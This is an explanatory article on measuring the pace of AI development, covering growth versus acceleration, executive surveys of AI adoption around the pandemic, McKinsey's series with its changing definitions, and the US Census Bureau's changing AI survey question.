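# The pace of AI development since 2020: evidence from adoption, competition and measured progress

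## What "speeding up" means and what can be measured

The pace of artificial intelligence (AI) development is the speed at which AI systems gain new abilities and, in looser usage, the speed at which people and companies adopt them. Since 2020, journalists, executives and researchers have often said that this pace has risen. They point to surveys in which more companies report using AI, talk of an arms race, firms that hurry out a product because a rival has one, growth in research papers and computing power, and faster gains on tests of AI models' abilities. Whether anyone can tell if AI development has sped up depends largely on which of these they mean and whether it has been measured in the same way for long enough.

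In 2020 the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next) that could write passable prose from a short prompt. ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced the general public to such models, followed in November 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, the earliest reasoning models in the records of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. In 2025 and 2026 people increasingly used models as agents, giving them whole tasks instead of asking one question at a time. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported in June that most use of Claude a year earlier had been conversational, and that sessions now increasingly consisted of long-running tasks.

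### Level, growth and acceleration

The large changes in AI between GPT-3 and the agents could have happened at a steady pace. The level of a quantity is its size at one date, such as the share of firms that use AI this month. Growth is the change in level between two dates. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of change, so detecting it takes measurements from at least three dates, because two dates give only one rate.

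METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* gives a time horizon of 36 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022 and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model of late 2025. This 270-fold rise is equally consistent with a steady doubling about every five months, slow growth that later sped up, or fast growth that had already ended.

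People who say that AI is speeding up may mean that more people use it, that it improves quickly, or that it improves faster than it used to. Only the last of these is a claim about acceleration. More firms can start using AI even if the models have not changed since last year, and models can improve quickly for a decade at a constant rate. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news story about METR's chart, confuses fast improvement with acceleration when it describes the chart's exponential trend as "a doubling in growth". The length of the tasks doubled roughly every seven months, and if that interval stays the same, the growth rate has not changed.

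### A quantity that quadruples every year

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that the world's installed AI computing capacity doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year. Starting from 1 unit, capacity would reach 4, 16, 64 and 256 over four years, with yearly gains of 3, 12, 48 and 192. The growth rate stays constant, but on an ordinary chart the line looks almost flat and then shoots upward, so a reader could easily mistake the bend for the moment when growth sped up.

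A stock that quadruples every year grows by 300 percent each year, so its growth rate never rises. If K(t) is the stock after t years, then K(t) = K(0) × 4^t and log K(t) = log K(0) + t × log 4, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In absolute terms an exponential is always gaining speed, so for anything that grows by multiplication (computing power, revenue, time horizons) it is useful to call it acceleration only when the *growth rate* rises, for example from fourfold one year to fivefold the next. The line on the logarithmic chart then bends upward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes an extreme case, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity itself. AI that speeds up the research behind the next AI could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, although limits usually slow growth long before the curve approaches infinity.

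Acceleration is hard to see by eye on a logarithmic chart. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd plotted the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) on such a chart, and the line looks fairly straight. Yet revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026.

A claim of acceleration also needs a baseline, and two working definitions supply one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of 18 forecasters, defined progress in terms of "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, that counts as a fourfold step. Progress would have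 tripled in speed if some two-year period before 2029 brought as large a relative increase as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Steady exponential growth would rightly fail this test. However, METR saw signs that some forecasters had understood the terms differently. Anthropic's safety policy sets a stricter baseline. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress must run at twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's own contribution rather than, say, a burst of spending on chips.

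### An S-shaped adoption curve

Shares behave differently because they cannot pass 100 percent. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, with few people adopting at first, then many in a short time, then the rest slowly. A standard formula for the share of users is p = 1/(1+e^(-0.5t)), with t in years and the halfway point at t = 0.

| Year (t) | Share of firms using the technology | Gain over two years | Multiple of the share two years before | Users per non-user |
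|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12% | | | 0.14 |
| −2 | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 73% | 23 points | 1.5 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 88% | 15 points | 1.2 | 7.39 |

A survey covering the first three of these years would show adoption accelerating, with a gain of 15 points followed by one of 23, while a survey covering the last three would show it slowing, with a gain of 23 followed by one of 15. Percentage growth in the number of users falls throughout, but the number of users per non-user grows by the same factor, about 2.7, at every step. The technology did not change in any of these years, and neither did the 0.5 in the formula. Rising gains in an adoption survey are therefore expected in the lower half of an ordinary S-curve, and they do not show whether AI itself is improving faster.

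Capability may also follow S-curves. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits progress into two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each of which improves and then levels off. Multiplying their two curves gives one much like METR's exponential. On this account, progress speeds up during the steep part of a new S-curve and stays fast only as long as people keep developing new technologies. The paper also suggested that reasoning might level off in the near future, which looks doubtful as of late 2026. Even so, a period of faster progress does not by itself show that the long-term trend has sped up.

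### Four kinds of indicator

Nobody can observe the pace of AI directly, so people use indicators, which are countable things that stand in for it. These indicators fall into four kinds.

Indicators of AI use include payment records, company revenue and the adoption rate, which is the share of firms, workers or people who report using AI or are observed using it, under a stated definition and over a stated period. These indicators track how far AI has spread, which can change because of price, fashion or free trials.

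Rivalry can be measured by how often the press presents AI as a race and by whether companies bring releases forward in response to competitors. These measures are at best evidence that companies have a motive to hurry, and that motive may not be to build more capable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that competitive pressure is shifting toward cost, reliability and usefulness.

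Inputs to research are papers, researchers and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some of the most informative inputs are internal to companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power, because the public cannot otherwise see either. Any input is hard to interpret because it is unknown how much progress a given amount of effort produces. *From AGI to ASI* says that exponential growth in effective compute might produce only linear growth in capability, or exponential growth, or anything between. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, by contrast, computing power grows at a constant rate while progress accelerates, because more capable models make the research more productive.

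Capability indicators come closest to measuring whether AI development is speeding up. They include scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), METR's time horizon, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI uses many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model.

### Tests of a good indicator

An indicator needs a stable definition, because figures from before and after a change in the question, sample or method cannot safely be joined. The US Census Bureau changed the AI question in its business survey, and Anthropic had to rework its study of how people use Claude once chat transcripts no longer captured what they were doing. OpenAI's data on pretraining loss avoid this problem because OpenAI scored 13 of its models on one fixed dataset. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly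 it predicts, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast, and a change in the measure cannot explain the difference.

Adoption rates also depend on what a survey counts. A firm-weighted survey counts a bakery and a bank once each, while an employment-weighted survey counts each firm in proportion to its workers. The two methods can give quite different rates for the same month. Small or selective samples are a bigger problem. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report from Anthropic, judged that a survey inside the company provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

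A shifting mix can make a total accelerate even when none of its parts does. Suppose one company has revenue of 90 that triples every year and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold. Their total goes from 100 to 370, then 1,810, then 12,430, so its yearly growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.9-fold, although each company grows at a constant rate. Todd found much the same pattern behind his revenue figures, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. A changing mix of models can also distort measures of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a correction for release dates, because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster when it isn't.

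A benchmark on which the best models score 97 percent is saturated, meaning it can register almost no further improvement. Its curve flattens, as at the top of the S in the table above, even if the models keep improving. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, dropped a well-known set of science questions from its index in September for this reason and added harder tasks. This leaves more room to measure improvement but also changes what the index measures.

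 Stability and headroom pull against each other, and any index that runs for years has to trade one for the other.

As the evidence moves inside companies, it becomes harder to find sources that don't stand to gain from the answer. A firm that sells AI services has a reason to report that everyone is buying them. A developer can train its models toward a public test, which is why Artificial Analysis now gives more weight to tests it keeps private. Outside inspection only partly solves the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors deep access and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred, but readers cannot retrace its reasoning.

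Specialists disagree most about the last test, a link to capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for pretraining loss as a shared measure of pace because he thinks other training methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomes the data but points out that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. A company could make large gains at that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

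Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing scale can measure acceleration. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call her 50 percent better. He argues that benchmarks likewise rank models without measuring the distances between them, and acceleration is a claim about those distances. The Epoch index rises in a fairly straight line while the time horizon curves upward, but Lewis considers them essentially the same graph with the vertical axis stretched. If the time horizon were proportional to capability, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released less than three months apart, would exceed all earlier progress.

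This is a serious objection to reading much into a gentle curve, since a change of scale can straighten the curve or bend it the other way. The objection is weaker for a sudden kink, because stretching the axis smoothly cannot remove the kink or change its date. A kink therefore needs some explanation, though the explanation may still lie in the tests. Lewis notes that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the 2024 speed-up, which appears in both the Epoch index and the time horizon, could reflect a flaw the two measures share.

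## The 2021 claim that AI adoption soared, and the surveys of executives

Much of the early discussion of AI speeding up after 2020 was about adoption, and much of the evidence came from surveys of executives. A prominent example is the Harvard Business Review article *AI Adoption Skyrocketed Over the Last 18 Months*, published on September 27, 2021. The 18 months in the headline began around March 2020, when the Covid pandemic took hold, but the article gives no figure for the share of companies using AI at the start or end of that period.

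Its case for a rise consists mainly of two surveys in which executives reported that their own companies had sped up. In one, by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, 52 percent of companies had accelerated their AI adoption plans because of Covid. In the other, by the polling firm Harris Poll with the company Appen, 55 percent had accelerated their AI strategy in 2020, and 67 percent expected to accelerate it further in 2021. The remaining evidence is mostly opinion and anecdote. The opening example is the snack maker Frito-Lay, which compressed five years of digital plans into six months and launched an online shop in 30 days, but a company can build an online shop without AI.

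Neither survey covered the end of the eighteen months. PwC conducted its survey in October 2020 and Appen conducted its own in March 2021, according to the trade article *AI is now core to business success*. The newest adoption data behind the headline were about six months old when the headline appeared.

### Who answered and who paid

PwC's own research arm ran the survey. According to PwC's *2021 AI Predictions*, the 1,032 respondents were US executives involved in their organizations' AI strategies, and 71 percent held C-suite titles. *Navigating the top 5 AI trends facing your business*, an article from PwC's Australian branch, adds that they worked at US companies "that are using AI". If so, the survey could not have detected a rise in the share of companies using AI, because every company in its sample already used it.

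The wording also changed between PwC's report and the headline. PwC reported that 52 percent of respondents had "accelerated their AI approach" in the wake of the pandemic. Harvard Business Review wrote of "adoption plans" instead, and its headline referred simply to adoption. It is unclear how much the 52 percent had done. Asked about their top changes, 40 percent of the companies that had accelerated named new uses for AI and 40 percent named higher investment. On the natural reading of those figures, only about a fifth of all respondents (0.52 × 0.40) worked at a company that had accelerated and named higher investment as a top change.

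PwC published one figure for the level of AI adoption. A quarter of respondents said adoption was widespread in their organizations, up from 18 percent the year before. This suggests that AI was spreading within companies that already used it, though each executive decided what counted as widespread.

Appen, which sells data for training AI systems, hired Harris Poll to survey 501 people who make decisions about AI for *The Current State of AI 2021* (2021). Half were business leaders and half were technical leaders, and all were directors or above at companies with at least 100 employees. When Appen (2021) announced the results in June, it stressed that companies with an external data provider, such as Appen, were twice as likely as others to speed up their AI work significantly. The 55 percent may still accurately reflect the respondents' answers, but their jobs involved pushing AI forward,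 and Appen stood to gain if other companies felt left behind.

Coverage of the Appen survey also conflated spending on AI with its use. AIwire's *Enterprise AI Adoption Up Significantly Since 2020 Amid COVID-19 Challenges* (2021) refers to adoption in its title but opens by reporting that AI budgets were up significantly.

### Surveys that asked how many companies used AI

Five weeks before that headline, AIwire (2021) had covered a survey showing that AI adoption had not yet risen sharply. IBM, which sells AI software and services, expected the rate to rise later in 2021 as the effects of the pandemic receded.

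For IBM's *Global AI Adoption Index 2021*, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 5,501 people with a say in their companies' IT decisions in April 2021, in the United States, China, India, Singapore, Europe and Latin America. Thirty-one percent said that their company had deployed AI, and another 43 percent that it was exploring AI. These shares were similar to IBM's findings for 2020, and IBM called business adoption "basically flat" in its press release (2021). In the same survey, 43 percent of respondents said that their company had accelerated its rollout of AI because of the pandemic.

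The title of IBM's press release suggested growth, which IBM had a commercial reason to report because it sells AI. Its flat result is therefore more credible than a rise would have been.

A second survey of adoption levels came from 451 Research, a technology research unit of S&P Global. Haider (2021) reported in January 2021 that 59 percent of enterprises in that year's survey had machine learning in production or at the proof-of-concept stage (a trial to see whether an idea works), up from 57 percent in 2020. Adoption in the United States rose by about 9 percentage points. Since the worldwide figure rose by only 2, adoption elsewhere must have fallen, unless the mix of respondents changed or the two figures measure different things.

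451 Research also reported that 28 percent of US companies and 40 percent of companies elsewhere had slowed the rollout of their AI projects in response to the pandemic. A journalist using only those two figures could have written that Covid had held AI back.

### How a company can speed up without changing the total

The executives who said they had sped up and the IT staff whose answers showed a flat adoption rate were probably both telling the truth, because a company can speed up its rollout of AI without changing the adoption rate. If a manufacturer had moved the launch of its first AI system from 2023 to 2022, its managers could rightly have said in April 2021 that they had accelerated their rollout, but the company would still have counted as a non-user. A bank that already used AI to detect fraud and then added it to customer service would also have sped up, but it would have counted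 as a user both before and after.

IBM's results contain direct evidence of companies like the manufacturer. Of the respondents, 43 percent reported a faster rollout of AI, but only 31 percent reported having deployed it at all. So at least 12 percent of respondents reported a faster rollout of AI that their company had not yet deployed.

Plans can also fail. In 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey asked respondents at organizations using AI whether they expected AI to reduce their total workforce over the coming year, and 32 percent did. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that a year later only 14 percent reported that this had happened. The gap concerns jobs, so it does not show how many of the AI plans of 2020 failed, but it is a reason to discount the 67 percent in Appen's survey who expected to speed up further.

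The question is easy to answer with a yes, because few people responsible for a company's AI strategy want to report that they made no progress during a crisis, and "accelerated" can mean anything from a new budget to more frequent meetings. The question also has no baseline, so respondents must compare what their company did with what it would have done without the pandemic, which nobody observed. Companies that shut down their AI teams in 2020 may also have had no AI decision-maker left for Appen or PwC to survey.

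Fewer people tended to report acceleration in surveys that also let them report no change or a slowdown. *Pandemic Doesn't Impact Plans to Implement AI Initiatives* (Embedded Computing Design, April 2021) covered a survey of business leaders in which a third said that the pandemic had accelerated their AI plans and nearly 40 percent said that their plans were unchanged. In June 2020, McKinsey asked whether companies already using AI had increased, decreased or not changed their investment in it because of the pandemic. Most of the 81 respondents at the companies earning the most from AI reported an increase, but fewer than 30 percent of the other 949 did, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020* (2020). The surveys also differ in date, sample and subject, so the lower figures don't show how much the wording mattered. They do suggest that the "more than half" in the Harvard Business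 Review article was near the top of the range.

Questions of this kind are also poor at detecting a change of pace. If most companies report every year that they are speeding up, the answers soon stop being informative about speed. Appen had already reported in 2020 that nearly half of companies had accelerated their AI strategies. The next survey's 55 percent referred to the same year, and the 67 percent referred to the year after.

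### Executives who thought AI was moving too fast

*Thriving in an AI World* (2021), from KPMG, another accounting and consulting firm, reports a survey of 950 business and IT decision-makers with at least a moderate knowledge of AI. The research firm Ketchum Analytics conducted it in January 2021. Half of the respondents said their organization had sped up its adoption of AI in response to the pandemic, and in industrial manufacturing the share was 72 percent. Forty-four percent thought their industry was adopting AI faster than it should, but 85 percent wanted their own organization to go faster. At least 29 percent must have held both views, since the two shares add up to 129 percent.

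KPMG attributed the result to executives' fear of being left behind. Swami Chandrasekaran, one of its AI specialists, suspected that people worry about the speed of their industry mainly when their own organization cannot match it. KPMG also pointed to the newness of the technology and the lack of settled rules for its use. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one the 44 percent could rise without any company adopting AI faster. Someone who says that adoption is "too fast" is comparing the speed they have heard about with the speed they think is right, so a change in either can change their answer.

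In September 2019, 23 percent of retail executives and 33 percent of technology executives told KPMG that AI was moving too fast in their industry. By January 2021, the figure was 49 percent in both. Over the same period, the share who considered AI in business more hype than reality rose from 64 to 75 percent in retail and from 42 to 75 percent in financial services. These answers are better evidence that executives believed others were moving ahead with AI and felt they had to follow than of how quickly companies were putting it to work, since so many of the same people thought it was mostly hype.

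KPMG also found a higher level of adoption, with 79 percent of respondents saying that AI was at least moderately functional in their organization. KPMG described this as up dramatically on its previous survey, and it supports the Harvard Business Review headline more than any other result from these months. But the survey covered only companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, or $100 million in healthcare and life sciences, and KPMG's 2019 survey had covered a different set of industries. IBM's survey three months later, in which a quarter of respondents worked at companies with 50 employees or fewer, put deployment at 31 percent. Because the two surveys sampled such different companies, IBM's lower figure is not evidence that AI use fell.

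In May 2021 the host of a podcast from MIT Technology Review (2021) nonetheless cited KPMG's survey as evidence that the rate of AI adoption was "increasing, and fast". The magazine's custom publishing division had produced the episode in association with KPMG.

### McKinsey's series, 2017 to 2026

McKinsey has published a figure for AI use for every year since 2017. The series covers the years before, during and after the pandemic, which is long enough to show a change of pace. McKinsey conducts the survey online among people at all levels of organizations and weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP. If a country accounts for 2 percent of the responses and 4 percent of world GDP, each of its answers counts double.

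The table shows the share of respondents who said their organization used AI. The last column shows the ratio of users to non-users, which grows by the same factor every year on a standard S-curve.

| Year | Share reporting AI use | What counted as use | Users per non-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20% | AI in a core part of the business, or at scale | 0.3 |
| 2018 | 47% | At least one AI capability embedded in processes or products | 0.9 |
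| 2019 | 58% | Same as 2018 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 50% | AI adopted in at least one business function | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 56% | Same as 2020 | 1.3 |
| 2022 | 50% | Same as 2020 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 55% | Same as 2020 | 1.2 |
| 2024, first figure | 72% | Same as 2020 | 2.6 |
| 2024, second figure | 78% | Same as 2020 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 88% | Regular use of AI in at least one function | 7.3 |
| 2026 | 89% | Same as 2025 | 8.1 |

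The definitions come from the notes to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) and to the 2026 report by Tinkoff and colleagues. Changes in definition break the series in 2018, 2020 and 2025. McKinsey's chart has two points for 2024, 72 and 78 percent. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* (2025) plots 72 percent for 2024 but describes the 88 percent of 2025 as an increase of ten points, which is correct only from 78 percent. IDM's *McKinsey*, a news item on the 2025 survey, also gives 78 percent for 2024.

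The jump from 20 to 47 percent in 2018 is largely uninterpretable because the definition of adoption changed. A company whose only AI was a chatbot on its website would have counted as an adopter in 2018 but not in 2017. McKinsey's list of capabilities also included robotic process automation, software that carries out routine clerical steps. McKinsey's *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018) acknowledges that some people would not call this AI. In 2022 McKinsey still wrote that adoption had "more than doubled" since 2017, and VentureBeat (2022) reported that adoption had accelerated over those five years. From 2018 to 2022, adoption rose from 47 to 50 percent.

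The second break coincides with the pandemic. The share fell from 58 percent in 2019 to 50 percent in June 2020, and McKinsey noted that it had asked about adoption differently the year before. The drop might reflect the new question, companies abandoning AI projects in the first months of Covid, or a different set of respondents. McKinsey concluded only that there was "no increase in AI adoption".

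The definition stayed the same from 2020 to 2024, so the series is more useful for those years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021) reported that the share rose from 50 percent in June 2020 to 56 percent in the early summer of 2021. This period covers most of Harvard Business Review's eighteen months, so there is some support for a rise, though six points is a modest increase for a headline to describe as "skyrocketed". McKinsey found the largest increase at companies based in emerging economies, from 45 to 57 percent, whereas 451 Research had found the gains in the United States.

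In 2022 the share fell six points, back to 50 percent. Taken literally, about one in nine of the organizations using AI in 2021 had stopped a year later, which seems unlikely. Chance is not a good explanation either, because the samples ranged from 2,395 people in 2020 to 1,492 in 2022, and in simple random samples of that size a difference of more than about three and a half points would be rare. More likely, the kind of people who answered varied from year to year, and the GDP weights could magnify such differences. If so, the 2021 rise is no more reliable as evidence of a change in adoption than the 2022 fall.

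McKinsey could check for this by following the same people over time. It did so in 2026 with 552 respondents who had also taken part in 2025, and their answers on jobs matched those of the full sample. The figures for 2020 to 2022 come with no such check.

Michael Chui, a McKinsey partner, told VentureBeat that the plateau in adoption had surprised him. McKinsey said that saturation did not explain it, and Chui suggested that companies had discovered how much they would have to reorganize to use AI well.

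The average number of AI capabilities that organizations had put to work, such as computer vision or text understanding, rose from 2.3 in 2019 to 3.1 in 2020 and 3.9 in 2021, then stayed at 3.8 in 2022. Part of that increase is an artifact, because McKinsey lengthened its list of capabilities from 9 in 2018 to 15 in 2022, which let respondents select more of them. Still, the increase fits with PwC's finding that widespread adoption rose among companies already using AI. The evidence is thin, but the surveys are compatible with existing users doing more with AI during the pandemic while few new ones joined them.

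### The rise after 2022

The large increase came later. The share of McKinsey's respondents who reported that their organizations used AI rose from 50 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2023, and then to 72 and 78 percent in the two figures for 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, explains much of the timing. McKinsey's first figure for generative AI use was 33 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. By 2024 it had reached 71 percent, more than the share that had reported using AI of any kind a year before.

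This is acceleration in the strict sense, at least for adoption. The ratio of users to non-users was 1.0 in both 2020 and 2022. It then grew 1.2-fold in a year, and 2.9-fold the next year using the second figure for 2024. No single S-curve has that shape. Because the definition stayed the same throughout, new wording cannot explain the change after 2022.

Adoption may have risen after 2022 because it took less effort. Before then, a company typically needed data, specialists and a project to use AI. Afterwards it could buy subscriptions to a chatbot, and an organization whose marketing staff drafted emails with one could reasonably answer yes when asked whether it used AI. The models had also improved enormously, but a yes-or-no question about use cannot separate the effect of better models from that of easier access. Adoption had not tracked capability in the earlier years either. GPT-3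 came out in 2020, but the share of organizations using AI was no higher two years later.

The share reached 88 percent in 2025, under the new definition of regular use, and 89 percent in the survey that Tinkoff and colleagues ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. The 100 percent limit explains only part of this slowdown. If the ratio of users to non-users had doubled again, as it did between the second figure for 2024 and 2025, the share in 2026 would have been about 94 percent. The practical limit could be well below 100 percent, because some of the remaining organizations may have no use for AI and some respondents may not know what their colleagues do with it.

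Other measures in the same survey were further from 100 percent and could still show growth. Among organizations using AI, the share scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent between 2025 and 2026. The share scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent among organizations with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones. About the same share of respondents as the year before, 37 percent, attributed some of their organization's operating profit to AI. The headline share barely changed in 2026, so it missed large companies' growing use of agents.

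The 89 percent figure also doesn't measure the share of the world's companies that use AI. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents in 2026 worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion, which very few businesses reach, and McKinsey counts a whole multinational as a user even if only one department uses AI. Official surveys that include businesses of all sizes, such as the US Census Bureau's, produce far lower figures.

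## The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses and its changing question

The main official source on AI adoption by American companies is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which has included questions about AI since September 2023. BTOS runs every two weeks and has a far larger sample than McKinsey's annual survey, so it should show a change of pace within months. But the Bureau has changed the wording of its main AI question twice, which splits the three years of results into three separate series.

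Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) gives results under the first wording. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running record of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, covers results since November 2025.

| What the question asks about | When the Bureau asked it | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to early October 2025 | 3.7% | about 10% |
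| AI "in any of its business functions" | November 17, 2025 to October 18, 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | Since October 19, 2026 | 24.2% | 25.0% |

### How the survey works

Every year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. It sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business receives it every twelve weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that the sample takes the same percentage of businesses from each industry and state. The sample includes only businesses with employees, and it leaves out farms and some other kinds of business.

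The published rate is firm-weighted, and 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, so it mostly describes small businesses.

Responding to the survey is voluntary. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, reports about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, or roughly one in ten of the businesses contacted. The Bureau weights the answers to correct for differences in response by state, industry and size. It cannot correct for every other difference between businesses that answer and those that don't, but interest in AI is unlikely to be the main one, because most of the 24 core questions concern matters such as hiring, prices and demand. PwC and Appen, by contrast, deliberately surveyed people in charge of AI.

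In a simple random sample of 20,000 responses with a true rate of 10 percent, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate) would be about 0.2 percentage points. The survey's weighting probably makes the actual standard error somewhat larger. This is precise enough to follow the national rate, but estimates for a single industry or firm size are much less precise.

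The Bureau also replaces the entire sample once a year. It did so on August 12, 2024 and July 14, 2025, and the next replacement was due at the end of July 2026. For twelve weeks after each replacement, every business that answers is answering for the first time. Businesses willing to answer a fourth time may differ from those that answer once, so a change in trend near one of these dates may be due to the new sample.

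### From 3.7 to about 10 percent

The survey originally asked businesses whether they had used AI in producing goods or services in the last two weeks. It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples.

Allen found that the rate grew by 68 percent, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from 5.7 to 9.6 percent. The rate was 3.7 percent in September 2023, so it had risen by 2.0 points in the previous year.

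An ordinary S-curve would produce most of that difference in its early years. The ratio of users to non-users rose about 1.6-fold in the first year and 1.8-fold in the second. This slight acceleration depends heavily on the starting figure. If the true rate in September 2023 had been 3.3 percent, the ratio would have grown by the same factor in both years.

Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, finds a sharper change by fitting two connected straight lines to the whole series. The slope rises from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 25, 2024. Poleg calls the result exploratory, because the method searches for the date that fits best and so tends to find a bend somewhere. The date is also less than two weeks after the Bureau replaced its sample. A new sample could shift the measured level of adoption, and because the two lines must meet, some of that shift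 would appear as a steeper slope. But the new sample could hardly explain a year of faster growth, and the 3.9 points that Allen measured came after the replacement.

Allen found that growth in AI use slowed in the second quarter of 2025, both nationally and in most of the five large industries he examined. Finance was the exception, with use up 127 percent in the year to September. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and despite the slowdown, the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that.

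### What the broader question found

The Bureau last used the first wording in early October 2025. It then missed three surveys because of a federal government shutdown. When collection resumed on November 17, the question covered the use of AI in any of the business's functions, with the same examples as before. In the first results from the new wording, 17.3 percent of businesses reported using AI.

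Very little of that jump can be growth. Because of the missing surveys, the last result from the old question and the first from the new one were eight weeks apart, and at 3.9 points a year adoption would have risen by only 0.6 points. The other six or seven points come from businesses that used AI in marketing, accounting or administration and had been answering no to the old question.

The effect varied widely between industries. By Allen's comparison, the measured rate rose by 47 percent in professional services, such as law, consulting and accounting, and by 159 percent in manufacturing. This makes sense given the old wording. A law firm that drafted contracts with AI could already answer yes because it was using AI to produce its service, while a furniture maker that wrote its advertisements with AI could answer yes only if it read the question loosely.

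The broader question also counts a lot of light use. The Bureau asked a longer set of questions between November 2025 and February 2026. Tabarrok reports from the results that 85 percent of firms using generative AI said they used it to write or edit documents and email. Sixty-four percent of AI users had changed nothing about the business to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on the same data, found that 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

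### The comparison with Europe

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical agency, coordinates a business survey that had asked the broader question all along. It lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. It also asks what the firm uses them for, so researchers can compare production use with total use in the same firms.

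The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses European data to estimate how much AI use the Census Bureau's first wording missed. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it in production. Among firms that used AI, 35 percent used it for marketing and sales, the most common purpose, and 21 percent used it in production.

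In early 2025, BTOS found that about 7 percent of US firms used AI in production, compared with a European average of about 4 percent. If use in production and use of any kind were related as they are in Europe, 34 percent of US firms would be expected to use AI in some form, about the same share as in the Netherlands. When asked the new question, 17 percent of US firms reported using it.

The measured rate rose, as predicted, and the St. Louis Fed takes this as confirmation that the old wording had hidden most business use of AI. But the prediction was much too high. The broader question raised the measured rate about 1.7-fold, while the European data implied more than a fourfold rise. The 34 percent prediction was also based on early 2025, when the rate under the old question was 7 percent. By October that rate had reached 10 percent, from which the same method predicts 45.4 percent, as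 the economists acknowledge in a note.

Firm size doesn't seem to be the main explanation. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the economists found that dropping those firms from BTOS made little difference.

They put more weight on the form of the question. BTOS asks one general question with a few examples, and someone who reads a list of eight technologies may recognize a tool they would not have thought of as AI. They note that the Bureau's longer sets of AI questions, which list more technologies and functions, find higher rates. But the size of this effect is unclear, because the headline rate in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* is 18 percent, about the same as the regular survey's.

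Allen suggests that businesses may still think BTOS is asking about substantial use, because the original question was meant to capture that. In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of respondents also said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Even if all those firms had been using it, the rate would have been about 28 percent, still below 34 percent.

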